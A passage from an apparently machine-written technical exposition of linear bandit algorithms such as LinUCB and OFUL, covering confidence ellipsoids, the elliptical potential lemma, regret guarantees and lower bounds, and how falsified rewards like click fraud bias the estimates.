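For the chosen arm x, the formula turns w² into w²/(1 + w²), where w is the arm's norm under V_t⁻¹, so each choice of x raises 1/w² by exactly 1. Choosing other arms never lowers 1/w². Since 1/w² starts at λ/‖x‖², an arm that the algorithm has chosen n times has a norm of at most 1/√(n + λ/‖x‖²), and its bonus is therefore below β_t/√n.

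When λ is at least 1 and no feature vector is longer than 1, a single round can cut any arm's norm by a factor of at most √2. This is because V_{t+1} is then at most 2V_t, as Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020) note in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*.

### How fast the radius grows

The simplified radius uses the trace inequality det V_t ≤ (λ + nL²/d)^d after n choices, so the squared noise part of β_t is at most R²(d log(1 + nL²/(dλ)) + 2 log(1/δ)). With everything but time held fixed, β_t therefore grows no faster than √(d log t). The trace inequality is tight when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the radius grows fastest when the algorithm spreads its choices evenly over the d directions. If it always chooses the same feature vector, only one eigenvalue grows, and log(1 + nL²/λ) replaces d log(1 + nL²/(dλ)).

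The radius grows very slowly. In the two-arm case with even play, its noise part is 0.37 after 100 rounds and would take about 5 × 10²⁰ rounds to reach 1, the size of the allowance for the penalty. If an arm gets a fixed share of the rounds, its norm falls like 1/√t, so its bonus falls like √(log t/t).

Choosing an arm always lowers its own bonus if δ is below 0.6. The choice adds R² log(1 + w²) to the squared noise part of β_t, which is already at least 2R² log(1/δ) and therefore more than R². So β_t² grows by a smaller factor than 1 + w², the factor by which the arm's squared norm falls.

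The table shows the two-arm case (R = 0.1, S = λ = 1, δ = 0.05) under two fixed schedules, one that alternates between the arms and one that plays only arm 1.

| Rounds played | β_t, equal play | Bonus of each arm, equal play | Bonus of arm 1, only arm 1 played | Bonus of arm 2, only arm 1 played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 1.39 |
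| 1,000,000 | 1.57 | 0.0022 | 0.0014 | 1.45 |

### Arms that stay uncertain

The last column of the table shows that a bandit algorithm's uncertainty does not shrink for every arm as data accumulate. A million rewards from arm 1 provide no information about arm 2, so arm 2's norm stays at 1 and its bonus equals β_t, which keeps growing.

The score of an arm in constant use settles near its true average reward, while the score of an arm that gains no information keeps rising slowly without limit. Eventually the neglected arm has the highest score, and the algorithm tries it again. LinUCB would never produce the record in the last two columns, because arm 2 outscores arm 1 from the second round on.

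What LinUCB does produce is a balance between the scores. Fan, Tan and Wei (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB*, write it for an ordinary bandit as

μ_1 + β/√n_1 = μ_2 + β/√n_2 = … = μ_K + β/√n_K,

where μ_a is the average reward of arm a and n_a is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it. If one arm scored higher than the rest, the algorithm would choose it until its score came down. The best arm's bonus becomes tiny, so an inferior arm's bonus must approach the gap between its average reward and the best one. It stays there.

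The two-arm case, with its gap of 0.1, behaves this way. If every reward equals its mean, LinUCB chooses arm 1 in about 25 of the first 100 rounds, 150 of the first 10,000 and 208 of the first million. The arm's bonus at those points is about 0.27, 0.12 and 0.104. After round 10,000, LinUCB chooses arm 1 about once every 17,000 rounds, just often enough to offset the growth of β_t.

The algorithm thus tries an inferior arm on the order of log T times, and the ellipsoid's half-axis for that arm stops shrinking. The error of the estimate still falls like 1/√(log T), a result that Fan and colleagues take from work by Khamaru and Zhang in 2024. The algorithm ends up with a decent estimate of the bad arm but a bonus that is much too large.

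Part of this comes from using one radius for all directions. For the ordinary bandit, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also built a separate interval for each arm, whose width depends only on how often the algorithm has chosen that arm. The interval doesn't widen while the arm goes unchosen, so the algorithm can drop an arm for good. If the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm chooses an arm with gap Δ at most 3 + (16/Δ²) log(2K/(Δδ)) times, however long it runs. When the two-arm case is rescaled to that noise level, the bound for arm 1 is 73 choices.

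The drawback is that when the intervals are wrong, which happens with probability up to δ, the algorithm may drop the best arm for good and lose a fixed amount in every later round. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that keeping the expected loss small over t rounds requires δ = 1/t, which brings the logarithm back. Under the shared radius with fixed δ, β_t keeps growing slowly, so the algorithm can return to a wrongly neglected arm, though perhaps very late.

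When feature vectors overlap, data from other arms reduce a neglected arm's uncertainty, but only to a limit. In the worked example, the third arm has features (0.8, 0.6) and had a squared norm of 0.64/5 + 0.36/2. Playing arm 1 more often shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second stays at 0.18 until the algorithm plays an arm that measures the second weight. Once the first term is close to zero, the third arm's bonus rises with β_t, like that of any neglected arm.

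### The elliptical potential lemma

Some arms, then, may stay uncertain for ever. The regret in a round, however, is at most twice the bonus of the arm that the algorithm chose in that round, and there is a firm limit on how uncertain the chosen arms can be in total. For any feature vectors of length at most L,

Σ min(1, ‖x_s‖²_{V_s⁻¹}) ≤ 2 log(det V_{n+1}/λ^d) ≤ 2d log(1 + nL²/(dλ)), summed over s = 1, …, n.

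This is the elliptical potential lemma. Its proof tracks the determinant.

1. Let v = V_s^(−1/2)x_s, whose squared length is w_s² = ‖x_s‖²_{V_s⁻¹}. The update then factors as V_{s+1} = V_s^(1/2)(I + vvᵀ)V_s^(1/2). The matrix I + vvᵀ stretches the direction of v by 1 + w_s² and leaves every perpendicular direction alone, so its determinant is 1 + w_s². Hence det V_{s+1} = (1 + w_s²) det V_s.
2. Over n rounds, log(det V_{n+1}/λ^d) is therefore the sum of log(1 + w_s²).
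3. For every u ≥ 0, min(1, u) is at most 2 log(1 + u). At u = 1 the right side is about 1.39, and between 0 and 1 the logarithm curves above the straight line. Beyond 1 the left side stays at 1 while the right side keeps rising. Applying this to each w_s² gives the first inequality of the lemma.
4. The trace inequality bounds the determinant and gives the second.

The proof uses no probability and does not depend on the rewards, so the lemma holds for any sequence of feature vectors, including one an opponent picked to keep the algorithm uncertain. Doubling the number of rounds adds at most 2d log 2, or about 1.4d, to the bound.

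In the two-arm case, the k-th choice of an arm has a squared norm of 1/k. After 10,000 rounds of equal play, the squared norms sum to 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/5000) ≈ 18.2, while the lemma's bound is 34.1. Since log(1 + u) is at most u, the sum is at least log(det V_{n+1}/λ^d), which is 17.0 here. So when no squared norm exceeds 1, the first inequality overstates the sum by at most a factor of two.

Carpentier and colleagues reach the bound through the eigenvalues, which shows more directly where the logarithm comes from. Choosing x_t adds ‖x_t‖² to the sum of the eigenvalues of V_t, and no eigenvalue falls. They prove that the squared norm of x_t under the updated inverse is at most the sum of each eigenvalue's increase divided by its new value, so an increase of a given size contributes less when the eigenvalue is larger. For each eigenvalue, these ratios add up over all rounds to at most the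 integral of 1/μ from λ to its final size, which is a logarithm.

The logarithm in the lemma's bound is necessary. Carpentier and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Li, Wang and Zhou that, even with a single feature, some sequences make the plain sum of the norms reach order √(T log T), the most the lemma allows. One such sequence starts with very short features and lengthens them in proportion to √V_t, which keeps the norm the same in every round. When the single feature has constant length, the sum is only of order √T.

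The cap at 1 in the lemma matters only when λ is smaller than L². With λ = 0.01, if the first arm chosen has length 1, its squared norm is 100, which is too large for a logarithm of moderate size to cover. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues remove the cap by requiring λ ≥ max(1, L²). The capped version needs no such condition on the starting matrix, as the proof in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) shows. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) generalises the uncapped lemma to any positive definite starting matrix and to other powers of the norm.

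The argument predates linear bandits. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace it to papers on least-squares regression by Lai, Robbins and Wei (1979) and Lai and Wei (1982), and say that most of their version can be extracted from Dani, Hayes and Kakade.

### How often the algorithm can be very unsure

The lemma implies that the chosen arm's norm exceeds a threshold ε ≤ 1 in at most 2d log(1 + nL²/(dλ))/ε² of the first n rounds. This bound grows with n, but a more careful count gives one that does not depend on n.

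*Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) gives such a count for features of length at most 1. Let H be the number of rounds in which the chosen arm's squared norm exceeds 1, and build a second matrix from λI and the feature vectors of those rounds alone. This matrix is never larger than V_s, so the vectors are at least as long under its inverse, and each of them at least doubles its determinant. By the trace inequality the determinant is at most (λ + H/d)^d. Together these give

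2^H ≤ (1 + H/(dλ))^d.

The left side grows exponentially in H and the right side only polynomially, so H is bounded. Solving the inequality for H gives H ≤ (2d/log 2) log(1 + 1/(λ log 2)), which does not depend on the number of rounds.

For the two-arm case with λ = 0.01, this allows at most 28 such rounds. The true number is two, the first try of each arm. The same reasoning works for any threshold ε on the norm, with 1 + ε² in place of 2. For ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, it allows about 1,300 rounds, while the two-arm case can have no more than 198. These counts assume a fixed norm threshold, but the norm needed to produce a bonus of a given size falls slowly as β_t rises. The number of rounds with a large bonus can therefore still grow slowly over time.

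### Different directions shrink at different speeds

With two fixed arms, the ellipsoid either shrinks quickly along an axis or stops shrinking. With a richer set of arms, it shrinks at a rate in between. Fan and colleagues study LinUCB when every vector in the unit ball is available each round and θ* has length 1. The best arm is then θ*, and arms very close to it are almost as good.

At first, for a number of rounds of order β²d, the bonus outweighs the estimated reward. The algorithm therefore favors the directions it has explored least, and all eigenvalues grow about evenly, like t/d. After that, its choices line up with θ*, and the eigenvalue in that direction grows almost like t while the others grow like √t.

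A rough calculation shows where √t comes from. Suppose the algorithm already knows θ* well, and let μ be the eigenvalue in each direction perpendicular to it. An arm tilted away from θ* by a small angle φ earns about φ²/2 less, but its squared norm is 1/t + φ²/μ. Maximising the score −φ²/2 + β√(1/t + φ²/μ) gives a tilt of φ² = β²/μ − μ/t. Each round therefore adds φ² of new information, which the d − 1 perpendicular directions share. The growth that satisfies this is

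μ = β√(2t/(d + 1)).

Fan and colleagues prove exactly this rate for the end of the run, for a β that stays constant during the run, is large compared with d²(R√(d + log log T) + 1), and grows with T only like a power of log T.

With d = 2, β = 10 and a million rounds, the formula gives an eigenvalue of about 8,200 perpendicular to θ* and nearly a million along it. The ellipse therefore has half-axes of 0.11 perpendicular to θ* and 0.01 along it. Both half-axes shrink to zero as T grows, but the estimate's error falls only as T^(−1/4), whereas independent sampling in all directions would give T^(−1/2). Simulations show the same rates.

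How fast the smallest eigenvalue grows depends more on the shape of the arm set than on the details of LinUCB. *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets* (2022) proves that if the arm set curves smoothly around the best arm, any algorithm with expected regret of order √T must have a smallest expected eigenvalue of at least order √T. For separate, well-spaced arms, the corresponding lower bound by Lattimore and Szepesvári is only logarithmic. The eigenvalue can grow faster than either bound when the set of options changes. When Fan and colleagues ran LinUCB on film recommendations, offering a few random films each time, the smallest eigenvalue grew in proportion to T because the changing options provided the exploration.

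They also measured how the estimate's error compares with the radius. When LinUCB collects the data, the largest error over all T rounds, in the norm of V_t, grows only like √(log log T) with probability at least 1 − 1/log T. At a million rounds log log T is about 2.6, and at 10¹² it is about 3.3. A confidence set must still grow with log t if it has to hold for every possible way of choosing arms. But late in a LinUCB run the bonus far exceeds the typical error, so LinUCB retries poor arms more because of the radius than because of unlucky data.

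### Successive ellipsoids are not nested

A new ellipsoid need not lie inside the previous one, because its centre moves and it does not shrink in every direction. In the worked example, after four choices of arm 1 and one of arm 2, the half-axes are 0.576 and 0.911. One more choice of arm 1 shortens the first to 0.527 and lengthens the second to 0.913. The estimate for arm 2 stays at 0.3, so the largest value of the second weight in the ellipse rises from 1.211 to 1.213, and the ellipse now includes some parameters that the algorithm had ruled out.

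The ellipsoid's centre also moves, because each reward changes the estimate. A run of unlucky noise can move part of the ellipsoid outside the previous one, even along a direction in which it has narrowed.

The guarantee covers all rounds at once, so the bounds would stay valid without any of this growth. With probability at least 1 − δ, θ* lies in every ellipsoid, so it also lies in their intersection, which never grows. The intersection isn't an ellipsoid and has no closed-form bonus, but for arms with fixed features, a simple substitute is to score each arm by the lowest upper confidence bound it has had so far. An untried arm 2 would then stay at 1.24 instead of rising to 1.45. This also removes the retries, and with them the chance to recover if the bounds were wrong.

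The slow growth of the determinant also saves computation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues propose a version of OFUL that recomputes its optimistic parameter only when det V_t has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last time. They prove that when a design matrix grows, the squared norm of any direction rises by at most the same factor as the determinant. Between updates, the uncertainty about any arm computed from the old matrix is therefore at most √(1 + C) times what the current matrix would give. With C = 1, the two-arm case needs fewer than 40 recomputations in a million rounds. In their two-dimensional simulation, this version used about 350 times less computation and had similar regret.

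## How much regret does the method guarantee, and could another do better?

The limit on one round's regret and the elliptical potential lemma together bound the regret of a whole run.

### The proof

Write r_t for the regret in round t and w_t = ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} for the norm of the arm that the algorithm chose.

1. In every round, r_t ≤ 2β_t w_t. This step needs θ* to lie in the ellipsoid. It does so in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ if rewards are linear with one fixed θ*, the noise is R-sub-Gaussian given the past, and θ* is no longer than S. The algorithm must also pick the highest score among all the arms on offer.
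2. The radius factor never falls, so β_t ≤ β_T and the total regret is at most 2β_T Σ w_t.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ w_t ≤ √(T Σ w_t²). This is true of any T numbers.
4. By the potential lemma, Σ w_t² ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)). This needs a limit L on the length of the feature vectors, and λ ≥ L² so that no w_t exceeds 1.

The result is

Regret(T) ≤ 2β_T √(2Td log(1 + TL²/(dλ))).

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues handle smaller values of λ by assuming that average rewards lie between −1 and 1. The regret r_t in each round is then at most 2, so if β_t is at least 1, r_t is at most 2β_t·min(1, w_t), and the capped form of the lemma completes the proof.

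Since β_T is of order √(d log T), the bound is of order d√T log T, and the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. The bound does not depend on the number of arms, and it holds even if the pool of arms changes every round.

Only the first step involves the rewards. If θ* is outside the ellipsoid, the other three steps still hold, so the bonuses shrink at the usual rate even though the estimate is wrong, and the regret may grow in proportion to T.

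### What the guarantee is worth in the two-arm case

With d = 2, L = λ = S = 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the regret bound is about 1,730 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.17 per round, and about 22,700 after a million rounds, or 0.023 per round. The worst possible algorithm, which always chooses arm 1, loses only 0.1 per round, so the bound is vacuous until about round 35,000.

Much of the slack comes from the first step, which charges two bonuses in every round, including those in which the algorithm picks the best arm and loses nothing. A second bound avoids part of this by using the gap Δ between the best arm and the runner-up. The regret in a round is either 0 or at least Δ, so r_t ≤ r_t²/Δ. Summing the squares directly, without Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

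Regret(T) ≤ 8dβ_T² log(1 + TL²/(dλ))/Δ,

which grows like (log T)² instead of √T. The table compares the two bounds with the regret of LinUCB when every reward equals its mean.

| Rounds | Always arm 1 | General guarantee | Gap-dependent guarantee | LinUCB, rewards equal to their means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,730 | 2,990 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 22,700 | 5,160 | 21 |

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues sharpen the gap-dependent bound by noting that repeated plays of the best arm enlarge only one eigenvalue of the design matrix. The other d − 1 eigenvalues can grow only through inferior choices, which are few. For fixed δ, this reduces the order of the bound to (log T + d log log T)²/Δ, compared with d²(log T)³/Δ for the 2008 algorithm of Dani, Hayes and Kakade. Even LinUCB's actual regret of 21 is well above Lai and Robbins's long-run lower limit for two Gaussian arms,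 which is 2R² log T/Δ, or 2.8 at a million rounds.

These guarantees hold with probability 1 − δ, so they don't directly bound the expected regret. In the two-arm case, the 5% chance that the guarantee fails could add as much as 5,000 to the expected regret after a million rounds. Setting δ = 1/T removes almost all of that and raises the general guarantee by about 11%, to 25,100.

### Lower bounds

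When the arms fill a ball, no algorithm can improve much on d√T. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2026), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, give an explicit version. For the unit ball in d + 2 dimensions, any algorithm has regret of at least

min(Rd√T/16, BT/4)

for some θ* of length B, and such a θ* exists close to any given vector of that length.

Their proof starts from one vector and tilts it slightly, up or down, in each of d perpendicular directions, which gives 2^d candidates for θ*. To learn the sign of a tilt, the algorithm must play arms that lean in that direction, away from the best arm, and each of these plays adds regret. If it doesn't play them, it incurs a little regret in every round because its arm lacks the right tilt. With tilts of the right size, the regret either way is on the order of R√T per direction, or dR√T in total.

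Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved a d√T lower bound in 2008, using a set of arms whose size is exponential in d. OFUL's guarantee is larger by a factor of log T. Part of that factor is unavoidable if the set of arms is infinite and changes over time, since *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) gives a lower bound of order d√(T log T) in that case. *Tight Regret Bounds for Infinite-armed Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li and Chen, 2019) matched that bound up to powers of log log T. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) removed the log log T factors by reducing the problem with changing arms to one with a fixed set. So OFUL's guarantee is too large by a factor of about √(log T), which is 3.7 at a million rounds.

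The comparison is less favourable when there are few arms. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, proved an upper bound of order √(Td), times logarithmic factors in K and T, for a more complex variant of LinUCB. They also proved a lower bound of order √(Td). With 100 features, the upper bound is ten times smaller than d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. It holds only if the whole sequence of arms is fixed in advance. A news site breaks this condition if its editors drop articles that got few clicks, because the available articles then depend on past rewards.

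*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (Jin, 2026) works out how much regret such reactions can cause. An opponent who knows θ* and sees the history can offer arms that point along the current errors of the estimate, and hide one good arm among K that look alike. Each such set of arms reveals a little about θ*, which limits how often this works. For K ≤ d and T ≥ d², the best achievable regret is of order K^(1/4)√(dT), up to logarithms. With d = K = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 32√T, compared with 10√T for arms fixed in advance and 100√T for OFUL's guarantee.

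When the number of arms K exceeds the number of features d, the best regret rate rises with log K and reaches d√T only when log K is of order d. The LinUCB and OFUL guarantee is therefore near-optimal only when K is exponential in d. But Jin's algorithms enumerate a huge family of possible corrections to the ridge estimate and do not run in polynomial time, whereas LinUCB only scores each arm once.

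### The first experiments

In a small 2011 simulation by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, OFUL beat ConfidenceBall, the algorithm of Dani, Hayes and Kakade. They took the arms and the parameter from the two-dimensional unit ball, used Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, and repeated the experiment ten times. A single two-dimensional problem with little noise is a narrow test, and because both algorithms are optimistic, the simulation does not compare optimism with other approaches.

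The version of OFUL that updates only when det V_t has grown by a factor of 1 + C saved most of the computation in the same experiment, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of √(1 + C), plus a small extra term. In a further test with a fixed computing budget, a larger C lowered the average regret per round because the algorithm completed more rounds.

The Yahoo! test of 2010 was far larger, but its radius had no valid guarantee. Li and colleagues derived a constant multiplier, 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), which is about 2.4 for δ = 0.05. They warned that it might be "conservatively large" and tuned it on 4.7 million visits logged on May 1, 2009. They then ran LinUCB once with the best value on about 36 million visits from May 3 to 9. During tuning, clicks typically rose with the multiplier and then fell, because too small a bonus made the algorithm miss good articles and too large a bonus made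 it waste visits on poor ones.

Li and colleagues split the traffic into a learning share, where each algorithm explored, and a deployment share, where the site showed the article with the best current estimate. The 12.5% gain in clicks was measured on the deployment share, against an ε-greedy rule that ignored the features. An ε-greedy rule that used the same features gained 10.8%, so most of the improvement came from the features rather than the confidence bounds.

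The bounds mattered more in the learning share, where LinUCB got 1.65 times as many clicks as random choice and ε-greedy with features got 1.31 times as many. They also mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shares some weights between articles gained 20.1% in the deployment share, compared with 8.8% for ε-greedy with the same features. No one knows θ* for real visitors, so the test could compare algorithms but not measure regret.

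### When optimism avoids the most useful arm

The worst-case guarantee holds for every instance. On a particular instance, an optimistic method's regret can grow at a rate far above the best achievable in the long run. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) proved this in *The End of Optimism?* for finite sets of fixed arms with Gaussian noise of variance 1.

They first determined what the best rate is. Call an algorithm consistent if its regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every instance. The regret of a consistent algorithm is at least c log T in the long run, where c is the smallest value of

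Σ a_x Δ_x, subject to ‖x‖²_{H⁻¹} ≤ Δ_x²/2 for every inferior arm x, with H = Σ a_x x xᵀ.

Here a_x log T is the number of times the algorithm plays arm x, and Δ_x is how far that arm's average reward falls below the best arm's. The constraint requires enough data to tell that every inferior arm is inferior, and the algorithm should collect those data with as little regret as possible.

Their counterexample has three arms in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1 − ε, 8αε), where ε is small and α is a constant for which the optimistic algorithm's squared radius is at most α log T. The true parameter is (1, 0), so the average rewards are 1, 0 and 1 − ε. The third arm would be best if the second weight were above 1/(8α), so the algorithm has to rule out a second weight that large.

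The second arm is the low-regret way to do so. It measures the second weight directly, and about 128α² log T plays are enough, each adding 1 to the regret. The third arm has only a tiny second feature, so using it alone would take about 2 log T/ε² plays, each adding ε, for a total regret of 2 log T/ε.

An optimistic algorithm stops playing the second arm after about 4α log T plays of it, because that arm's score is then below 1, while the first arm's score is at least 1 as long as θ* lies in the ellipsoid. The algorithm must get the rest of the information from the third arm, so its regret is at least of order log T/ε. The best rate, 128α² log T, does not depend on ε, so the ratio of the algorithm's regret to the best rate grows without limit as ε shrinks. Thompson sampling, which draws a parameter at random from a posterior distribution and plays the best arm for it, fails on the same instance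 because it also stops playing the second arm.

How much this matters depends on the length of the run. With α = 2 and ε = 0.0001, the optimistic algorithm's long-run regret is about 38 times the best rate. But each play of the third arm adds only 0.0001 to the regret, so it takes more than 4 billion rounds to accumulate that much. For roughly the first 90 million rounds, playing the third arm every time would give less regret than 512 log T, the best long-run rate. The counterexample therefore does not contradict the d√T log T guarantee.

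Lattimore and Szepesvári also built an algorithm that reaches the best rate. It briefly tries a small set of arms, solves the minimisation above with the estimated gaps, and follows the resulting plan. If the estimates later change too much, it discards the data and switches to an ordinary upper confidence bound rule. They called the strategy "extraordinarily naive". In their later textbook, they wrote that the known algorithms of this kind were not especially practical in finite time, and that finding a practical one remained an open problem.

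A simulation in *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (2019) shows the same trade-off at a smaller scale. Each round offered one of two sets of three arms. Each set had a best arm worth 1, a rival worth 0.9, and a worthless arm that was the most informative about the difference between the other two. Averaged over 100 runs, LinUCB had less regret at first than an algorithm based on the lower bound, but eventually had more.

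LinUCB can also explore too much. *Truncated LinUCB for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) proposes running LinUCB for a number of rounds proportional to d log T and then always choosing the arm with the highest estimated reward. When feature vectors vary randomly from round to round, this gives regret of order d log T, which is the best possible rate when d is small enough relative to T. Stopping the exploration somewhat too late increases regret by only a factor of log log T.

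### Dropping optimism on curved arm sets

If the arms fill an ellipsoid, an algorithm without optimism can reach the d√T lower bound without an extra logarithmic factor. E2TC (Explore-Explore-Then-Commit), which Zhang and colleagues first presented in 2025, does this. It plays the axes of the ellipsoid in turn, estimates θ* by least squares, and then plays the arm with the highest estimated reward until the end.

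Committing to one arm is safe here because the set of arms is curved, so a small error in the estimated direction causes regret proportional to the square of the error. On the unit ball, after N rounds of exploration, each later round adds regret of about d²R²/(‖θ*‖N). Each exploration round adds at most 2‖θ*‖. Setting N to about Rd√T/‖θ*‖ balances the two and gives total regret of order Rd√T. This N depends on the length of θ*, which is unknown, so E2TC begins with a warm-up phase that estimates it. OFUL instead needs the upper limit S as an input.

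For the two-dimensional unit ball with R = 0.1 and ‖θ*‖ = 1, E2TC's regret bound after a million rounds is about 2,490, while OFUL's, with S = λ = 1 and δ = 1/T, is about 25,100.

The two methods differ even more in computation. Zhang and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for OFUL's joint search over arms and parameters, even when the arms form a ball. In their 10,000-round experiments, they gave a commercial solver up to one second per round for this search. OFUL was about five orders of magnitude slower than E2TC, and they could not run it in reasonable time beyond four dimensions, but ran E2TC in up to 90. E2TC is not a substitute for LinUCB when the arms form a short list, because its proof relies on a fixed, curved set of arms. With separate arms, a small estimation error can lead E2TC to commit to the wrong arm, which adds the full gap to the regret in every remaining round.

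## What do false rewards do to the bounds?

The regret proof requires θ* to lie in the ellipsoid, but the algorithm builds the ellipsoid from recorded rewards, which someone may have falsified. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021) give click fraud as a typical case in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Networks of hijacked computers imitate real users and click on an advertisement, and the recommender system counts those clicks as genuine interest.

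The standard model adds one term to the reward equation:

r_s = x_sᵀθ* + η_s + c_s.

The corruption c_s is the difference between the recorded and true rewards in round s, and the corruption level C is the sum of |c_s| over all rounds. Regret is still measured with true average rewards, so false rewards can increase it only by changing which arms the algorithm chooses. The feature vectors are correct here. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which arms falsify their features but cannot change the rewards.

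Definitions of C differ in what the attacker knows. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker see the chosen arm and its reward before picking c_s. Zhao and colleagues have the attacker set a corruption for every arm before the algorithm chooses, and they count the largest one in each round. The two definitions are equivalent for LinUCB, because an attacker can predict its choices from the past data. An algorithm that chose partly at random would force the second kind of attacker to prepare corruptions in many more rounds.

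### The bias of the estimate

Putting the new reward equation into the ridge formula adds a third error term to the two from noise and penalty:

θ̂_t − θ* = V_t⁻¹ξ_t − λV_t⁻¹θ* + V_t⁻¹ Σ c_s x_s.

The corruption therefore shifts the estimated reward of an arm x by

Σ (xᵀV_t⁻¹x_s) c_s, summed over s < t.

The bias at x is the sum of the lies, each multiplied by its weight xᵀV_t⁻¹x_s, which is how much one extra unit of reward in round s raises the prediction for x. In the two-arm case, a lie about one arm has weight 0 for the other arm and 1/(n + 1) for its own, where n is the number of times its own arm has been tried. The bias for an arm is then the sum of the lies about it divided by n + 1.

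The bonus depends only on feature vectors and constants, not on rewards, so the bias shifts the upper and lower confidence bounds without changing the distance between them. If the bias is positive, the upper bound is too high and the algorithm tries the arm too often. If it is negative and large enough, the upper bound falls below the arm's true average reward despite the bonus. When this happens to the best arm, the first inequality in the optimism argument fails.

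When arms share features, the same false rewards can raise the estimates for some arms and lower them for others. Take the three arms from the worked example, where the third has features (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the algorithm has tried arm 1 and the third arm ten times each and never tried arm 2. If someone has raised each of arm 1's rewards by 0.2, the formula gives a bias of +0.16 for arm 1, +0.03 for the third arm and −0.17 for arm 2. The false rewards raise the estimated value of the first feature, so the regression attributes less of the third arm's reward to the second feature, which is the only feature arm 2 has.

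### Two limits on the bias

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias at x is at most ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} · ‖Σ c_s x_s‖_{V_t⁻¹}. There are two simple ways to bound the second factor.

The first adds up the lies one by one. No eigenvalue of V_t is below λ, so no feature vector has a norm above L/√λ under V_t⁻¹, and the triangle inequality gives

|bias at x| ≤ ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} · C·L/√λ.

He et al. call bounding the norm by L/√λ crude because it treats every falsified round as if the algorithm had no information about the chosen arm.

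The second treats the lies together. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the earlier feature vectors, and c the vector of lies. Then Σ c_s x_s = Xᵀc, and its squared length under V_t⁻¹ is

cᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀc.

The nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix between cᵀ and c have the form μ/(μ + λ), where μ is an eigenvalue of XᵀX. All are below 1, so the whole expression is at most cᵀc, and

|bias at x| ≤ ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} · √(Σ c_s²).

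*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) uses this argument for errors of at most ε in each of n rounds, where the vector of errors has squared length at most nε². Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply Cauchy–Schwarz a second time, which is simpler but adds a factor of √d.

Either limit can be the smaller one. If L is at least √λ, the second is never larger than the first, because √(Σ c_s²) cannot exceed C. The first can be smaller when the feature vectors are very short. For example, with L = 0.1, λ = 1 and one reward misreported by 1, the first limit is 0.1 times the norm of x and the second equals the norm.

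The attacker misreports the reward by 0.2 on each of 153 tries of arm 2, for a total of 30.6. The true bias is −0.199. The second limit is 0.199, which matches the bias in magnitude, while the first is 2.47, which is useless for rewards of this size. If the attacker had instead misreported one reward by 30.6, the bias would be the same and both limits would be 2.47.

### A steady lie

Random noise tends to cancel as data accumulate, but false rewards that all err in the same direction do not. If every reward of an arm is reported too low by ε, the bias after n tries is −εn/(n + 1), which approaches −ε, while the bonus keeps shrinking like 1/√n. More data therefore make the bounds narrower around the wrong value. Measured in the norm of V_t, the error from the false rewards grows like ε√n, while the radius factor β_t grows only like the square root of log t. Once ε√n is larger than β_t, the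 ellipsoid no longer contains θ*.

False rewards break the proof of the confidence bound because the effective noise, η_s + c_s, no longer has mean zero given the past. The imaginary gambler could get steadily richer by betting that this noise will be negative.

In the two-arm case, suppose an attacker lowers every recorded reward of arm 2, the better arm, by 0.2. Arm 2's average reward is 0.6, but the record shows 0.4, which is below arm 1's 0.5. All other rewards equal their means, as in the earlier calculations.

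| Rounds | Tries of arm 2 | Total of the lies | Estimate for arm 2 | Upper bound for arm 2 | Regret | Regret on honest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 5.2 | 0.385 | 0.649 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 17.6 | 0.396 | 0.546 | 91 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 153 | 30.6 | 0.397 | 0.514 | 985 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 210 | 42 | 0.398 | 0.501 | 99,979 | 21 |

For the first 230 rounds or so, the upper bound for arm 2 stays above its true average of 0.6, because the bonus is wide enough to offset the false rewards. Once arm 2 has been played 44 times, the bound falls below 0.6, and LinUCB plays arm 1 nearly all the time from then on. After 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 985 instead of 15.

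The falsified record looks exactly like honest data from a problem whose true parameter is (0.5, 0.4), the decoy that traps the greedy algorithm, so no statistical test on the recorded rewards alone could distinguish the two cases. Optimism doesn't help here, because each try of arm 2 only adds evidence for the decoy. LinUCB behaves correctly for θ* = (0.5, 0.4), and its guarantee holds for that parameter.

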